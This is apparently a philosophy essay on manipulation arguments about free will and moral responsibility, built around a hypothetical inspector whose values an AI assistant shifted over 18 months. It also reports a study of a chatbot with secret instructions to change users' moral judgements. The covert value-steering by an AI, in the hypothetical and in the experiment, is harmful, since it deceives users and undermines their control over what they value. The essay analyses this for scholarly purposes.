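Xiaofei Liu (2022) defends the manipulator-focused verdict with a case called Machine Induction, which De Marco (2022) quotes in full in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*. Plum grows up surrounded by radio signals that a machine sends out at random. Nobody designed the machine or controls it. The signals give him his character and values and lead him to think in particular ways, but he meets all the usual compatibilist conditions for responsibility. He plans to kill White and does so.

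Liu argues that this Plum doesn't differ in any relevant way from an ordinary person in a deterministic world. If we think ordinary people are responsible, we should think Plum is too, so his case is no objection to a manipulator-focused view. Liu then argues that bypassing theorists face a dilemma. If they excuse Plum because the signals bypassed his control over his mental life, they must also excuse everyone in a deterministic world, and so give up compatibilism. If they say he is responsible, they have taken the hard line.

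De Marco replies that it depends on what the signals did. In one version De Marco considers, the signals affect Plum for the first time and change his values as suddenly and drastically as the psychologists changed Sally's. This Plum meets all four parts of Mele's condition, so on Mele's view he has an excuse. Ordinary people in a deterministic world don't have this excuse, because most never go through such a change, even though other influences sometimes bypass their judgement.

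In other versions, a bypassing theorist can hold Plum responsible. If the signals only give him an occasional urge that he could resist, he is much like Carl, and few people would want to excuse him. A theorist who blames him can still excuse Sally, because she has lost far more.

Liu's argument is more convincing if the signals have surrounded Plum since birth. In that case, he had no earlier values to lose, and the signals are a strange part of the environment he grew up in, like an unusual climate. But this makes Plum similar to Ernie, not Natalie. The argument gives some reason to think people with odd beginnings can be responsible, but much less reason to blame a kind woman for what she did the day after a storm destroyed her kindness.

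### Plans that go wrong

Natalie's case isn't the only problem. De Marco and Cyr have devised several cases in which a manipulator's plan goes wrong. In one, another neighbour, Henry, sees Sally getting rid of George's body, so she kills him as well. The psychologists had planned only George's death, and they neither intended nor foresaw Henry's. In another, the psychologists mean to change a woman called Hallie so that she will kill her neighbour Steve, but they have the wrong address and change Sally instead, and she kills George.

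Waller's conditions excuse Sally for killing George in the original story, but not for killing Henry. If the psychologists had the wrong address, the conditions do not excuse her for killing George either. It is hard to believe that her blame depends on whether the psychologists had the right address, since she woke up with the same values in each story and had no more chance to refuse them when the address was wrong.

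Waller could relax the condition so that Sally has an excuse for any act that roughly fits what the manipulators intended. But suppose they wanted to make her bake a pie for her neighbour George, and botched the procedure so badly that she killed him. Killing George does not even roughly fit what they intended, yet Sally seems to have just as good an excuse as before.

Other views have difficulty with cases where the manipulator is unskilled. De Marco and Cyr imagine a surgeon who, at the start of his career, tries to turn a kind woman called Nelida into a killer and succeeds by luck. Most of his later patients die, and the survivors acquire traits such as an obsession with petting penguins. Nelida kills her neighbour Juan. Her own decision is a much stronger cause of the killing than the surgeon's, since almost any change in the circumstances would have ruined his operation. On Deery and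 Nahmias's account, then, she is the source of the act, while Sally, whose manipulators were competent, is not. Waller's view handles the case better, because on one reading Nelida's responsibility is undermined as long as the surgeon intended the killing and his intervention led to it.

In another pair of cases, Mac is driving a lorry carrying a machine that can replace people's values. He hits a rumble strip, his coffee cup falls on the button, and the machine replaces the values of Claudia, who is asleep on a passing bus. She goes home and kills her neighbour, Pablo. In one version Claudia is a stranger to Mac, while in the other he was on his way to her house to make exactly this change. In that second version, he learns of the accident and waits, but he would have used the machine on her later if the cup had not fallen.

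De Marco and Cyr suspect that Deery and Nahmias would have to judge these cases differently. If Claudia was a stranger, her own decision is the source of the killing. If she was Mac's target, his intention is a stable cause of it, because he would have made sure of the result anyway. Yaffe's view also separates the two cases. But in both cases the same cup fell on the same button and did the same thing to Claudia, and nothing Mac might have done later actually happened.

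Bypassing views handle all these accidents easily because they base responsibility on what happened to the person, but they still give no grounds for excusing Ernie. De Marco and Cyr don't conclude that manipulator-focused views must fail, and they think every existing view has some implausible consequence. Even so, blaming Ernie seems less implausible than blaming Natalie and Nelida.

### How people judge manipulated killers

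These arguments rely on what seems plausible to philosophers, who have usually read many such stories. Psychologists have tested how other people react and whether their reactions depend on the manipulator's intention.

*Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) reports seven experiments. Murray and Lombrozo recruited 480 people in the United States for each experiment through an online marketplace. Every participant read one short story in which something makes a person act and a third party dies as a result.

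In one story, a tourist on top of a skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The pill makes the businessman desperately want to kill someone, and he jumps up, knocks over the table and kills a man called Cedric, as the tourist had planned. In another version, a pigeon accidentally drops a nut into the coffee. The businessman would rather kill someone than be scalded, so he jumps up to kill Cedric.

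Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the businessman was morally responsible, acted of his own free will, deserved blame and caused the death. Murray and Lombrozo averaged these answers into one score, on which 4 is neutral. They then added features of manipulation one at a time to see which ones changed the score. The table gives the average scores across six stories for a person who meant to kill.

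| What differed between the versions | Score without this feature | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| A person fully manipulated the killer, instead of an accident setting him off | 5.74 | 3.52 |
| Someone intended the killer to act as he did, instead of only foreseeing it | 5.83 | 5.47 |
| Someone also intended the death, instead of only foreseeing it | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| Someone used a drug or similar means on the killer, instead of changing his surroundings | 5.42 | 3.63 |

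It made no significant difference whether a human or a non-human set off the chain of events by accident, whether a human did so by a deliberate act, or whether that human foresaw how the killer would react.

The manipulator's intentions affected people's judgements only slightly. In both versions of the last comparison, the manipulator wanted the victim dead. Participants still tended to hold the killer responsible when the manipulator brought about the death by changing the killer's surroundings, but not when he bypassed the killer's normal reasoning. Murray and Lombrozo conclude that ordinary judgements don't support both premises of the manipulation argument. People excuse the killer when someone has bypassed his reasoning, but determinism alone doesn't bypass anyone's reasoning.

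De Marco and Cyr point out that the pill and pigeon versions differ in how much the man changes as well as in whether somebody manipulates him. The pill gives a presumably normal businessman a desire to kill, whereas the man startled by the pigeon was already willing to kill to avoid a scalding. The comparison between the pill and a deliberately dropped nut has a similar problem. A story in which the drug falls into the coffee by accident could separate the two influences, but none of the seven experiments included one.

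Other results suggest that intention matters in its own right. Murray and Lombrozo report that Adam Feltz (2013) tested Pereboom's cases and found that people excused a man more if a person had manipulated him than if a brain tumour had "manipulated" him. Phillips and Shaw (2015) described workers who attacked a village because of something their government had done. Participants blamed the workers less if the government had intentionally manipulated them into attacking than if its influence was unintentional or worked in an unplanned way. De Marco and Cyr reply that this difference was small and that the workers' values did not change completely, as Sally's did.

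Chandra Sripada (2012) asked people about a man who kills a woman after an evil scientist has manipulated him. Participants assigned the man less free will and responsibility than if the scientist never carried out his plan. Sripada suggests that this depended on two other judgements: whether the killing reflected who the man really was, and whether the scientist had distorted the information available to the man. Both could also apply to someone whom nobody meant to manipulate.

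Murray and Lombrozo explain their results much as Deery and Nahmias explain why Ernie is excused. Someone who intends an outcome will usually find another way to reach it if something gets in the way. Romeo, unlike iron filings drawn to a magnet, will look for a way round a wall that separates him from Juliet. When a manipulator can reliably bring about an outcome despite obstacles, the outcome depends less on the person he is using, and people hold that person less responsible.

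This may explain why people partly excuse manipulated killers, but it doesn't show that they are right to do so. Murray and Lombrozo found that the effect also works in reverse. When someone set off a death that he foresaw but did not intend, his score was 5.74 if the other person also merely foresaw it, and 5.13 if the other person intended it. Yet the other person couldn't have influenced what he had already done. Participants seem to have divided up the blame to some extent, which is a mistake if blame isn't a fixed quantity. The small effects of intention alone may therefore partly reflect that mistake.

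The larger effect of bypassing is harder to dismiss, because it did not work in reverse in this way. It also fits a reason many philosophers would accept on reflection, namely that the killer had no chance to assess the desire he acted on.

No story in these experiments resembled Ernie's. In *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start*, Cova concludes that ordinary people's intuitions about such cases do not support the zygote argument. If most people blame Ernie, that doesn't prove compatibilism, but it makes the hard line on him easier to accept.

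### How much can a manipulator predict?

In *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails* (2023), Deery and Nahmias argue that nobody like Diana could exist in our universe, because she would need to know for certain what Ernie will do in thirty years. They think physics rules out such knowledge, which many philosophers have assumed would be possible in principle in a deterministic world.

They imagine a line of 5,000 dominoes that takes 500 seconds to fall. The last domino is meant to hit a switch that lights a "Happy New Year" sign at midnight. Just as someone knocks over the first domino, a flare leaves the sun. Its radiation reaches Earth about 500 seconds later and disables the switch, so the sign stays dark. Everything may have happened deterministically, but nobody standing next to the dominoes could have known about the flare when the first one fell, because no information travels faster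 than light.

Diana has the same problem on a larger scale. Ernie finds the wallet thirty years after she makes the zygote. Something that happens 29 light years away while she is making it could affect him before then, but she can't yet know about it because no signal travels faster than light. Even if she knows all the laws of nature and everything that any signal could have told her, she can't be certain what he will do.

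Deery and Nahmias conclude that the manipulation argument could at most rule out free will in deterministic worlds that allow perfect prediction. Our world, even if it is deterministic, isn't one of them. This limit weakens the argument's conclusion, but it does less to explain why Ernie might have an excuse. If Diana could be only 99.9 per cent sure of what he would do, she would still have made him to get the money stolen, and anyone inclined to excuse him before would probably still be. De Marco and Cyr make a related point about manipulators in general, which is that people form long-term plans and sometimes control one another without being able to predict anything perfectly.

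A manipulator who stays in contact with someone needs even less foresight. A thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees without a weather forecast because it responds to each change in temperature. An assistant that talks to Ruth every day can likewise respond to each change in what she says, so its operator would not have to know in January what she would think in June. The limits that Deery and Nahmias describe would therefore stop Diana, but not someone who wanted to steer a regular user of an AI system.

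### Manipulation without an intention

In variant (a), the operator intended users to put loyalty first, even if the assistant itself intended nothing. In variant (b), nobody wanted this, and it isn't obvious that a computer program can intend anything. If manipulating a person means intending to influence her, Ruth may have changed in variant (b) without anyone manipulating her.

Some philosophers define manipulation more broadly. Michael Klenk argues that it is careless influence, which means roughly that the manipulator wants his influence to work but does not care whether it works by helping the other person see good reasons. A salesman who praises a customer's taste only because praise sells sofas manipulates her in this sense, even if he doesn't lie and she can see what he is doing. We could extend the idea to variant (b), because the developers selected whatever kept people talking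 and did not care whether warm replies helped Ruth think well about loyalty.

This seems a fair description of what was wrong with the assistant. But it does not give Ruth much of an excuse, since people constantly meet careless influence of this kind. If the customer pays for her sofa with a stolen credit card, we don't blame her less because the salesman flattered her. Calling the assistant manipulative leaves open how much its influence reduced Ruth's control over what she came to value.

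We could also say that Ruth lost some autonomy, without calling it manipulation. A system chose which examples she saw, without her knowing on what basis, so she had less say in what she came to care about. This description fits variant (b) well, because a person can lose autonomy without anyone intending it. But if Fischer is right that responsibility doesn't require autonomy, Ruth could have lost some and still be fully to blame for the report.

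Yaffe's idea of tracking offers a more precise test. It doesn't require intention, so it can apply to a computer program. We can ask what the assistant would have done if Ruth had started to move back towards honesty.

Training may have given the assistant a fixed habit of responding warmly to loyalty. It would then have kept replying more coolly whenever Ruth defended honesty, and the pressure on her would have continued for as long as she used it. Nobody planned this, but it would have tended to push her back towards one ranking, as a jailer might. Alternatively, the assistant may have adapted to each user. If Ruth had begun to enjoy talking about honesty, it would have become warm about honesty instead. It would have been tracking whether she kept talking, and so would have favoured whatever ranking kept her interested.

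On Yaffe's view, only the assistant with the fixed habit might have reduced Ruth's freedom to put honesty first. Even that is doubtful, because Yaffe requires that a manipulator be able to enforce the limits he sets, and this assistant could not make her come back. The adaptive assistant is more like the storm, though unlike a storm it would have encouraged whatever she was already drawn to.

### Ruth's two variants

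Most manipulator-focused views do not clearly excuse Ruth in variant (a), even though the operator wanted her to change. The operator wanted her to put loyalty first, but it had never heard of the valve and did not intend her to falsify a report about it. Her act is rather like Sally's killing of Henry, in that it was the sort of thing someone with her new values would do, but nobody planned it.

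Waller's conditions therefore don't reduce Ruth's blame. They would reduce it if the operator had openly asked her to falsify the report and she had agreed. It would be odd if an open request gave her a better excuse than 18 months of hidden influence. Barnes's condition doesn't clearly excuse her either, since nobody communicated the idea of this false report to her.

Deery and Nahmias would probably regard Ruth as the source of the report. The operator's decision led to the report only because a colleague forgot a test, his job was at risk, and Ruth had kept using the assistant for a year and a half. If any of these had been different, she would not have written it. Once she had decided to sign, hardly anything could have prevented the report. Her decision was therefore a much more stable cause of it than the operator's.

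Herdova could say that Ruth was to some extent the operator's tool, since the operator secretly encouraged her ranking and may have had an interest in it. Yaffe's view helps her most, because it concerns how she responds to reasons in general and doesn't require that anyone planned this particular act. If the operator watched her answers and adjusted the assistant whenever she wavered, it was tracking her ranking. But she could still close the window, talk to her sister or take a holiday, so many more lives were open to her than to the prisoner in the dark room.

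Suppose instead that the operator wanted this particular report falsified. It knew about the valve, followed Ruth's conversations, and would have kept changing the assistant's replies until she gave in. Waller could then say that Ruth is less to blame, Yaffe could say that the operator left her few alternatives, and Deery and Nahmias might identify the operator's decision as the source of her act. A judge who takes these views seriously should therefore ask whether the operator had the particular act in mind, and what it would have done if she had resisted.

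The objection from Natalie still applies. An operator's readiness to do more doesn't affect Ruth if the operator never has to do more. She read the same words in variants (a) and (b). If those words gave her no fair chance to notice what was happening, she has some excuse in both variants. If she had a fair chance, it is hard to see why the operator's private hopes should excuse her.

The operator's intention can still be useful evidence. A company that wants to change people's values has a reason to hide the slant, test which replies work best, and correct any user who wavers. Each of these would affect Ruth's control over her ranking. A by-product of training can have the same effects, so the lack of a plan would not prove that she had a fair chance. An investigator who finds the operator's instructions knows what to look for in the conversations, but still has to read them to see how much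 of the slant Ruth could have noticed.

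## Checking whether the excuse would cover everyone

Suppose the investigator reads all 18 months of conversations and decides that Ruth had no fair chance to notice the slant, so she deserves little blame for the false report. The inspector who took a bribe then asks for the same leniency. He had no say in what made him greedy, and if determinism is true, causes outside his control fixed what he would do. The investigator needs a reason for excusing Ruth that doesn't also excuse the inspector. Philosophers disagree about whether there is such a reason and who has to provide one.

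### Does the manipulation do any work?

In *Aborting the zygote argument*, Kearns (2011) argues that compatibilists can resist the argument without finding the difference. In Mele's original wording, Ernie is not responsible "because of the way his zygote was produced". Kearns asks what this phrase could refer to.

The excuse might refer to determinism alone, but then only people who are already incompatibilists would accept the premise. If it refers to both determinism and Diana's manipulation, determinism without Diana could still leave people responsible, and the argument would not apply to ordinary people.

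Or it might refer to the manipulation alone. To separate this from determinism, Kearns imagines that Diana made Ernie with a small chance of being incapacitated every few seconds. He never is, and he carries out her plan for his whole life. Kearns thinks it is far from obvious that this Ernie has an excuse. Even if he does, the excuse would be hard to extend to ordinary people in a deterministic world. Mele defended the no-difference premise by comparing two universes in which the past and the laws settled everything Ernie did. In Kearns's story they don't, so the comparison no longer supports the premise.

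An incompatibilist could refuse to say why Ernie has an excuse and just ask us to agree that he does. Kearns replies that if our judgement doesn't depend on the manipulation, other people in deterministic worlds should seem just as unfree. He describes several worlds in which Diana makes Ernie but doesn't secretly control his life. In one, she miscalculates and he lives nothing like the life she planned. In another, she has no plan for him at all. In a third, he carries out her plan only because he finds out that she created him and is grateful to her. In the last, he discovers the plan, rebels, and lives a completely different life. In every case, the past and the laws of nature determine what he does, yet Kearns thinks only a committed incompatibilist would say that he isn't free.

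Kearns turns this into a dilemma for manipulation arguments in general. If the manipulation helps take away the person's responsibility, then she differs from ordinary people in a deterministic world. If it doesn't, the incompatibilist should be able to leave it out and describe a determined person who still obviously has an excuse, which Kearns doubts anyone can do.

Kadri Vihvelin's dilemma, as De Marco and Cyr explain it, is about why the first premise seems true. Suppose we excuse Ernie because we see him as Diana's tool. If being a tool is a good reason to excuse him, it doesn't apply to ordinary people, since nobody is using them. If it isn't a good reason, our reaction to Ernie is no evidence that he has an excuse.

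Kearns claims only that we could excuse Ernie without having any reason to excuse everyone else. He doesn't say whether Ernie is responsible, so his reply is, as he points out, neither hard-line nor soft-line. This may satisfy a compatibilist defending a theory, but the investigator has to reach a verdict on Ruth and explain it to the other inspector.

### What the manipulator might reveal

Incompatibilists can accept that the manipulation doesn't take away anyone's responsibility. They can say it shows that the person wasn't responsible to begin with, as a thermometer can show a fever without causing it. Todd makes the same kind of point with a new story about Diana in *Manipulation Arguments and the Freedom to do Otherwise*.

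In this story, Diana wants Ernie to face a choice between lying and telling the truth. She wants him to be free to tell the truth, but her plan fails unless he lies. For 29 years and 364 days, all goes well. Now Ernie is torn, and either choice would be in character, but Diana is perfectly relaxed. She explains that the causes she put in place guarantee that he will lie, although he is free not to. Todd finds this absurd, because she ought to be worried if the choice were really up to Ernie.

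Todd claims that her calm was good evidence that Ernie could not have told the truth. Her calm does not make him unfree. If she forgot whether she had done the calculation correctly and became nervous, Ernie would be no freer than before, because nothing about him would have changed.

This argument is about whether Ernie could have done otherwise, and Todd thinks it is more convincing than the claim that Ernie isn't responsible. But it threatens Ernie's responsibility only if responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise, which Fischer, following Frankfurt, denies because of cases like that of Jones and Black. A compatibilist who thinks Ernie could have told the truth might also say that Diana is calm because she knows what he will freely choose. Todd partly answers this by making Ernie torn, so that nobody can compare him to a woman who always orders vanilla ice cream and whose partner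 confidently predicts she will again.

Pereboom could reply to the dilemmas in a similar way, since he thinks the neuroscientists only make us notice causes we usually overlook. He would then expect a determined person without a manipulator to seem responsible, even though she isn't. Kearns's rebellious Ernie is hard to explain this way, because we know he lives in a deterministic world and may still feel that he has taken charge of his life. Pereboom would have to say that we have been told about the causes but are not really thinking about them.

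In *Manipulation and the zygote argument*, Schlosser suggests that Todd's kind of reply should make us less confident in our initial judgment that Ernie is excused. People excuse him because Diana has been added to the story. If her involvement doesn't affect whether he has an excuse, perhaps we reacted to something irrelevant. To conclude that determinism must excuse him, we would have to assume that our reaction was correct, and a compatibilist has no reason to assume that.

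### The match between Ernie and his world

Schlosser also proposes a difference between Ernie and ordinary people, which makes his view soft-line. He says that when we ask the usual question, whether it can matter how a zygote came about, we consider Ernie's creation separately from his later life. To get what she wanted, Diana had to fit the zygote's properties to every situation Ernie would meet over thirty years, so she couldn't have put the same zygote just anywhere. Nobody arranges such a match for an ordinary person, even in a deterministic world.

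To show that this matters, Schlosser describes Eduard, who grew up without Diana's help. Diana learns that Eduard would make and then break a promise in certain circumstances, and she arranges for him to be in them. This hardly seems to excuse him, because he is the sort of person who breaks promises and the circumstances only brought this out. Other circumstances shape people, either when they are too young to be responsible for the result or later, in ways for which they are at least partly responsible. Schlosser thinks that Eduard would not be responsible if Diana arranged all of these circumstances so that he would act as she wished. Schlosser says the same about Ernie.

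Many compatibilists would prefer this reply to a hard-line one if it worked. Schlosser points out that Fischer, who thinks Ernie is responsible, regards the result as a stalemate. An incompatibilist can still insist that Ernie's situation is disturbing and that ordinary life in a deterministic world is no better. She can't make that comparison if Ernie's situation differs from ordinary life in a way that matters.

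But the proposed difference depends on Diana's wishes, so it faces the objection from the storm. If the same zygote and circumstances had come together by chance, Ernie would have lived the same life, and Schlosser would have to hold him responsible for it. Schlosser admits that he is relying on his intuition about Eduard. Someone who already thinks that a planner's wishes can't affect what another person deserves probably won't share that intuition.

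Schlosser's account also gives little reason to excuse Ruth. Nobody planned her childhood, her job or her friendship with the colleague she protected. The operator influenced one part of her adult life, and Schlosser says whether such an influence matters depends on the details. An excuse based on the lack of a fair opportunity to notice the slant fits her case better. It also does not cover the inspector who took the bribe, provided he knew what he was being offered and had a normal opportunity to think about his greed.

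### When the choice was not determined

Some people seem to have an excuse even when their choice was open, so a judge may not be able to avoid all this by saying that determinism is false and that Ruth had a real choice. De Marco and Cyr adapt an example from Mele to show this. Paru was once as sweet as Sally, though she disliked her twin neighbours, Peter and Pecker. Manipulators change her values much as the psychologists changed Sally's. Until she decides, the past and the laws of nature leave open whether she will choose to kill Peter, choose to kill Pecker, or lose consciousness. She chooses to kill Peter and does so.

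De Marco and Cyr call stories like this, in which the manipulated person's act is not determined, "parallel cases". In the more elaborate versions, the person also meets the usual libertarian conditions for responsibility. Paru could have done something else given the same past and laws of nature. A libertarian might object that she never had a decent option, since her only alternative to killing someone was to faint. Matt King describes a variation with a good alternative as well as a bad one.

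King uses parallel cases against libertarians who defend the manipulation argument. These libertarians need to explain why the manipulated person isn't responsible in either the determined or the undetermined version. If they appeal to something peculiar to manipulation, they give up the no-difference premise. They could say instead that she is not the source of her act in the way responsibility requires, but then they would need an account of being a source that excludes everyone in a deterministic world and still includes some people in other worlds. Compatibilists reject such accounts, so a libertarian who relies on one assumes part of what the argument is meant to prove.

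She could also offer no further defence of the first premise. King thinks this is no better, because someone could build a parallel argument from a case like Paru's. If Paru isn't responsible and doesn't differ in any relevant way from ordinary people in an undetermined world, then those people aren't responsible either, and the argument threatens libertarianism as much as compatibilism.

Cyr (2016), in *The Parallel Manipulation Argument*, replies that incompatibilists can accept this option. He thinks King's use of the parallel argument is flawed, but that a modified version can serve a more limited purpose. Philosophers often start from a judgement about a case and look for the explanation afterwards, and most people who excuse Sally do so before they have a theory of what it takes to be the source of an act. A libertarian could also say that Paru differs from the rest of us because nobody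 replaced our values last night, but a compatibilist can say the same about Sally.

This is why parallel cases can at least show that libertarians face the same problem as compatibilists when the manipulation happens in mid-life. Original-design cases, in which someone designs the person from the start, are harder to match. In *Manipulation Arguments and Libertarian Accounts of Free Will*, Cyr says that earlier parallel arguments worked only against particular libertarian theories, and he offers a case meant to challenge all of them. De Marco and Cyr know of no other parallel case that involves original design. They admit that it is difficult to describe a designed person who meets libertarian conditions and still seems to have an excuse. If Diana leaves Ernie's choices open, he looks less like someone living out her plan, and Todd would add that she now has reason to worry that he won't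 follow it.

Ernie therefore remains a special problem for compatibilists, but Ruth is a problem for libertarians too. The operator changed her when she was already an adult, so a libertarian who wants to excuse her must, like a compatibilist, find something in those 18 months that ordinary people's lives lack. Paru's case need not reassure anyone about responsibility, since someone who finds that determined and undetermined people both have an excuse may conclude, as Pereboom does, that nobody is responsible in the basic desert sense.

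### Is determinism what takes responsibility away?

Mele originally concluded that determinism "precludes" free action and moral responsibility. Mickelson (2015), in *The Zygote Argument is invalid*, objects that his premises show at most that nobody is responsible in a deterministic world, not that determinism is the reason. Similarly, nobody wearing a red hat can jump over a house, but the hat is not the reason they can't.

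Mele had already been changing the argument, partly in response to concerns like Kearns's. He removed the first premise's phrase about how Ernie's zygote came about. In 2012 he limited the conclusion to moral responsibility and to human beings who develop from normal zygotes, but he still said that determinism precluded their being responsible. In 2013 he concluded only that, in any possible deterministic world, no such human being is responsible for anything. Mickelson accepts that this follows from Mele's premises. It is still an argument for incompatibilism in the sense used here, though Mickelson reserves that word for the claim that determinism itself makes people not responsible.

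To support that stronger claim, the argument needs a premise that identifies what took away Ernie's responsibility and a premise that ordinary people in a deterministic world have the same feature. Mickelson thinks an incompatibilist can defend the first only by showing that it best explains why Ernie isn't responsible. An incompatibilist could use another argument against compatibilism instead, but then the story about Diana would be unnecessary. De Marco accepted in 2016 that the original argument was invalid and proposed two repairs. Mickelson replies that one repeats a repair she had already suggested and that the other produces another invalid argument.

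Her own explanation, luck in a person's make-up, draws on Galen Strawson. He argues that to be responsible, people would have to be the ultimate origin of their own natures, which is impossible because they would have to create themselves out of nothing. If he is right, nobody is responsible in any world, whether or not its laws are deterministic.

When Ruth's colleague said that she never chose what shaped her, he gave a reason much like Strawson's. That reason would excuse the other inspector even if determinism were false.

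### If a little less blame is enough

So far, incompatibilists have tried to show that the manipulated person is not responsible at all. Todd thinks this makes their task needlessly hard. In 2011 he offered a weaker argument, which De Marco and Cyr set out in four lines. In plainer words, it says:

1. If Ernie deserves less blame than he otherwise would, then determinism on its own makes people deserve less blame.
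2. If determinism on its own makes people deserve less blame, compatibilism is false.
3. Ernie does deserve less blame than he otherwise would.
4. So compatibilism is false.

The third line is easier to accept than the claim that Ernie deserves no blame, because someone who hesitates to excuse him completely may still feel that he deserves less blame. A hard-line compatibilist such as Fischer can deny even this. Someone who focuses on the manipulator can accept the third line but reject the first, on the grounds that Ernie deserves less blame because of Diana, not determinism.

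Justin Capes and Hannah Tierney reject the second line. They argue that compatibilists can accept that determinism reduces responsibility. If someone who robs a till would deserve 100 units of blame in an undetermined world and 70 in a determined one, the robber in the determined world still deserves a good deal of blame, and compatibilism as Mele defines it is true. Todd could answer that most compatibilists never meant to concede even this much, and that they wanted to say that if a scientist proved determinism tomorrow, we would have no reason to go easier on anyone.

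Tierney (2012), in *A maneuver around the modified manipulation argument*, adds that Todd gives compatibilists a better answer to the original argument by treating responsibility as a matter of degree. They could say that people who excuse Plum completely are right that he deserves less blame but exaggerate how much less. Khoury (2013), in *Manipulation and mitigation*, rejects Tierney's reply but thinks compatibilists can make an argument as strong as Todd's. It might start from the judgement that Ernie deserves at least some blame, and infer that determined people can deserve blame too. If neither argument is stronger, Todd hasn't refuted compatibilism.

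The investigator can't avoid the problem by giving Ruth only a partial excuse. If she says Ruth deserves half the usual blame because her values came from outside her, the bribed inspector can ask for half as well. A partial excuse needs the same kind of explanation as a full one. The excuse works if Ruth had less opportunity than the inspector to see what was happening to her, and the reduction in blame can then reflect how much opportunity she lost.

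### Who may blame Ernie?

In *Manipulation and Moral Standing* (2012), Todd turns from the manipulated person to the manipulator. A person can deserve blame from some people while others lack the standing to blame her. For example, we may think a man who cheats at cards has no standing to complain when another player cheats.

In Todd's story, as De Marco and Cyr retell it, an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God creates a deterministic universe, knowing that Ernie will kill Jones for selfish reasons. It seems wrong for God to blame Ernie for this. A compatibilist who holds Ernie responsible has to explain why God in particular may not blame him. Perhaps blaming him would be hypocritical, or perhaps God is an accomplice. Todd argues that no such explanation succeeds, and that the best explanation is that Ernie isn't to blame at all.

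King objects that this doesn't explain what is special about God. If Ernie isn't blameworthy, nobody should blame him, including Jones's family. Yet it seems much worse for God to blame him than for the family to. A compatibilist can explain the contrast by saying that God lost his standing to blame Ernie because he intended the killing, while the family kept theirs. Other critics object to the story itself, because if God creates the best of all possible worlds and the killing is a necessary part of it, perhaps Ernie did nothing wrong.

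In *Does God have the moral standing to blame?*, Todd compares this with open theism, the view that the future is partly open and God leaves people's choices to them. He thinks God may then have the standing to blame them. This fits his claim that determining what someone does is the problem. But it also fits the compatibilist's answer, because a God who leaves people to choose need not intend their crimes.

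In variant (a), it would be outrageous for the operator to condemn Ruth publicly for putting loyalty first, because it had secretly encouraged her to do so. Anyone who feels this strongly may conclude that she isn't to blame. But the operator may have lost its standing to complain while the people who depended on the valve have kept theirs. To find out whether Ruth has an excuse, the investigator should ask whether it would be unfair for those people to blame her.

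### If the excuse does cover everyone

If the manipulation argument succeeds despite these replies, then in a deterministic world Ruth doesn't deserve blame for the report in the basic desert sense. The blame doesn't pass to the company that ran the assistant, because nobody there deserves it either. Its managers' decision to encourage loyalty resulted from causes that go back to before they were born. The argument excuses them even though they acted intentionally, just as it excuses Plum, who intended to kill White.

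If determinism is true, it applies to the managers as well as to Ruth, because it is a thesis about the whole world. If it is false, the argument gives no reason to excuse any of them. A shaper outside the laws of nature, as some people believe God is, would be an exception, but no company can claim that. So if the manipulation argument excuses Ruth, it also excuses any humans who shaped her.

Pereboom accepts that nobody deserves blame in this sense, but he thinks we may still protect people from those who are dangerous, much as we may quarantine someone with an infectious disease who did nothing to deserve it. A regulator could take the assistant offline and stop Ruth signing reports until it is clear that she will report forgotten tests. We can also ask those who caused harm to repair it, for instance by checking the valve and compensating anyone who was hurt.

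Pereboom also keeps moral address. We can tell Ruth that she did wrong, ask her why she did it, and urge her to think again about the people she put at risk, and we can say similar things to the managers. This makes sense because people can respond to reasons, whether or not they deserve to suffer for having ignored them. On this view the managers still have plenty to answer for, but they don't inherit blame that Ruth would otherwise deserve.

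Someone who wants to excuse Ruth and blame the managers therefore needs a soft-line reply, which must identify something the managers had and Ruth lacked, such as a fair chance to see what was influencing them. On a hard-line reply, the managers can also be blameworthy, but Ruth is still to blame for the report. No blame shifts from her to them, and each person is responsible for their own actions.

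A soft-line judge must also apply her reason for excusing Ruth to the managers. Suppose the woman who ordered the loyalty setting had talked to the same assistant every day for two years, and it had gradually led her to care more about the company than about its users. If she had no better chance than Ruth to notice this, the judge cannot excuse Ruth and hold this woman fully to blame merely because she held a higher position.

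## Establishing that an AI system changed someone's values

Every verdict on Ruth so far depends on the assumption that the conversations changed how she ranks loyalty and honesty. In a real inquiry, somebody would have to show this, and the operator's lawyer would point out that other events during those 18 months could have influenced her. Perhaps the colleague had become a close friend, or Ruth had seen an honest inspector lose his job. She might then have signed the report even if she had never used the assistant.

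Experiments can show what such conversations do to people in general. It takes a further argument to get from there to Ruth.

### A chatbot with secret instructions

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot can shift people's moral judgements without telling them it is trying to. The 53 participants, mostly students in Hong Kong, read eight short descriptions of bad behaviour and rated each from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). Three resemble Ruth's problem because they involve favouring friends or relatives. In one, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly.

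After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the same behaviour again. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the behaviour under secret instructions to change the rating. If the participant's first rating was above 5, it tried to make her more lenient, for example by bringing up the pressure the person was under or asking whether the damage could be undone. If her first rating was below 5, it tried to make her stricter by bringing up foreseeable harm and the duties of the person's role. In the other four rounds, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether she preferred dogs or cats. About two weeks later, 47 participants rated all eight behaviours again.

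| What the chatbot did | Average rating before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Pushed for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatted about something else (the same 47) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Participants also said how much punishment each person deserved. Overall, these answers moved slightly in the intended direction straight afterwards, but the difference had disappeared two weeks later.

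The effect sizes in the article need correcting. Psychologists often measure effect size with Cohen's *d*. For repeated ratings by the same people, *d* is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, a measure of how much they vary from person to person. Teng and colleagues turned each participant's changes into an index to compare the steered conversations with the neutral ones. For the immediate difference, they report *t*(50) = 3.514 and *d* = 0.181, but with 51 people, that *t* implies a *d* of 3.514/√51, or about 0.49.

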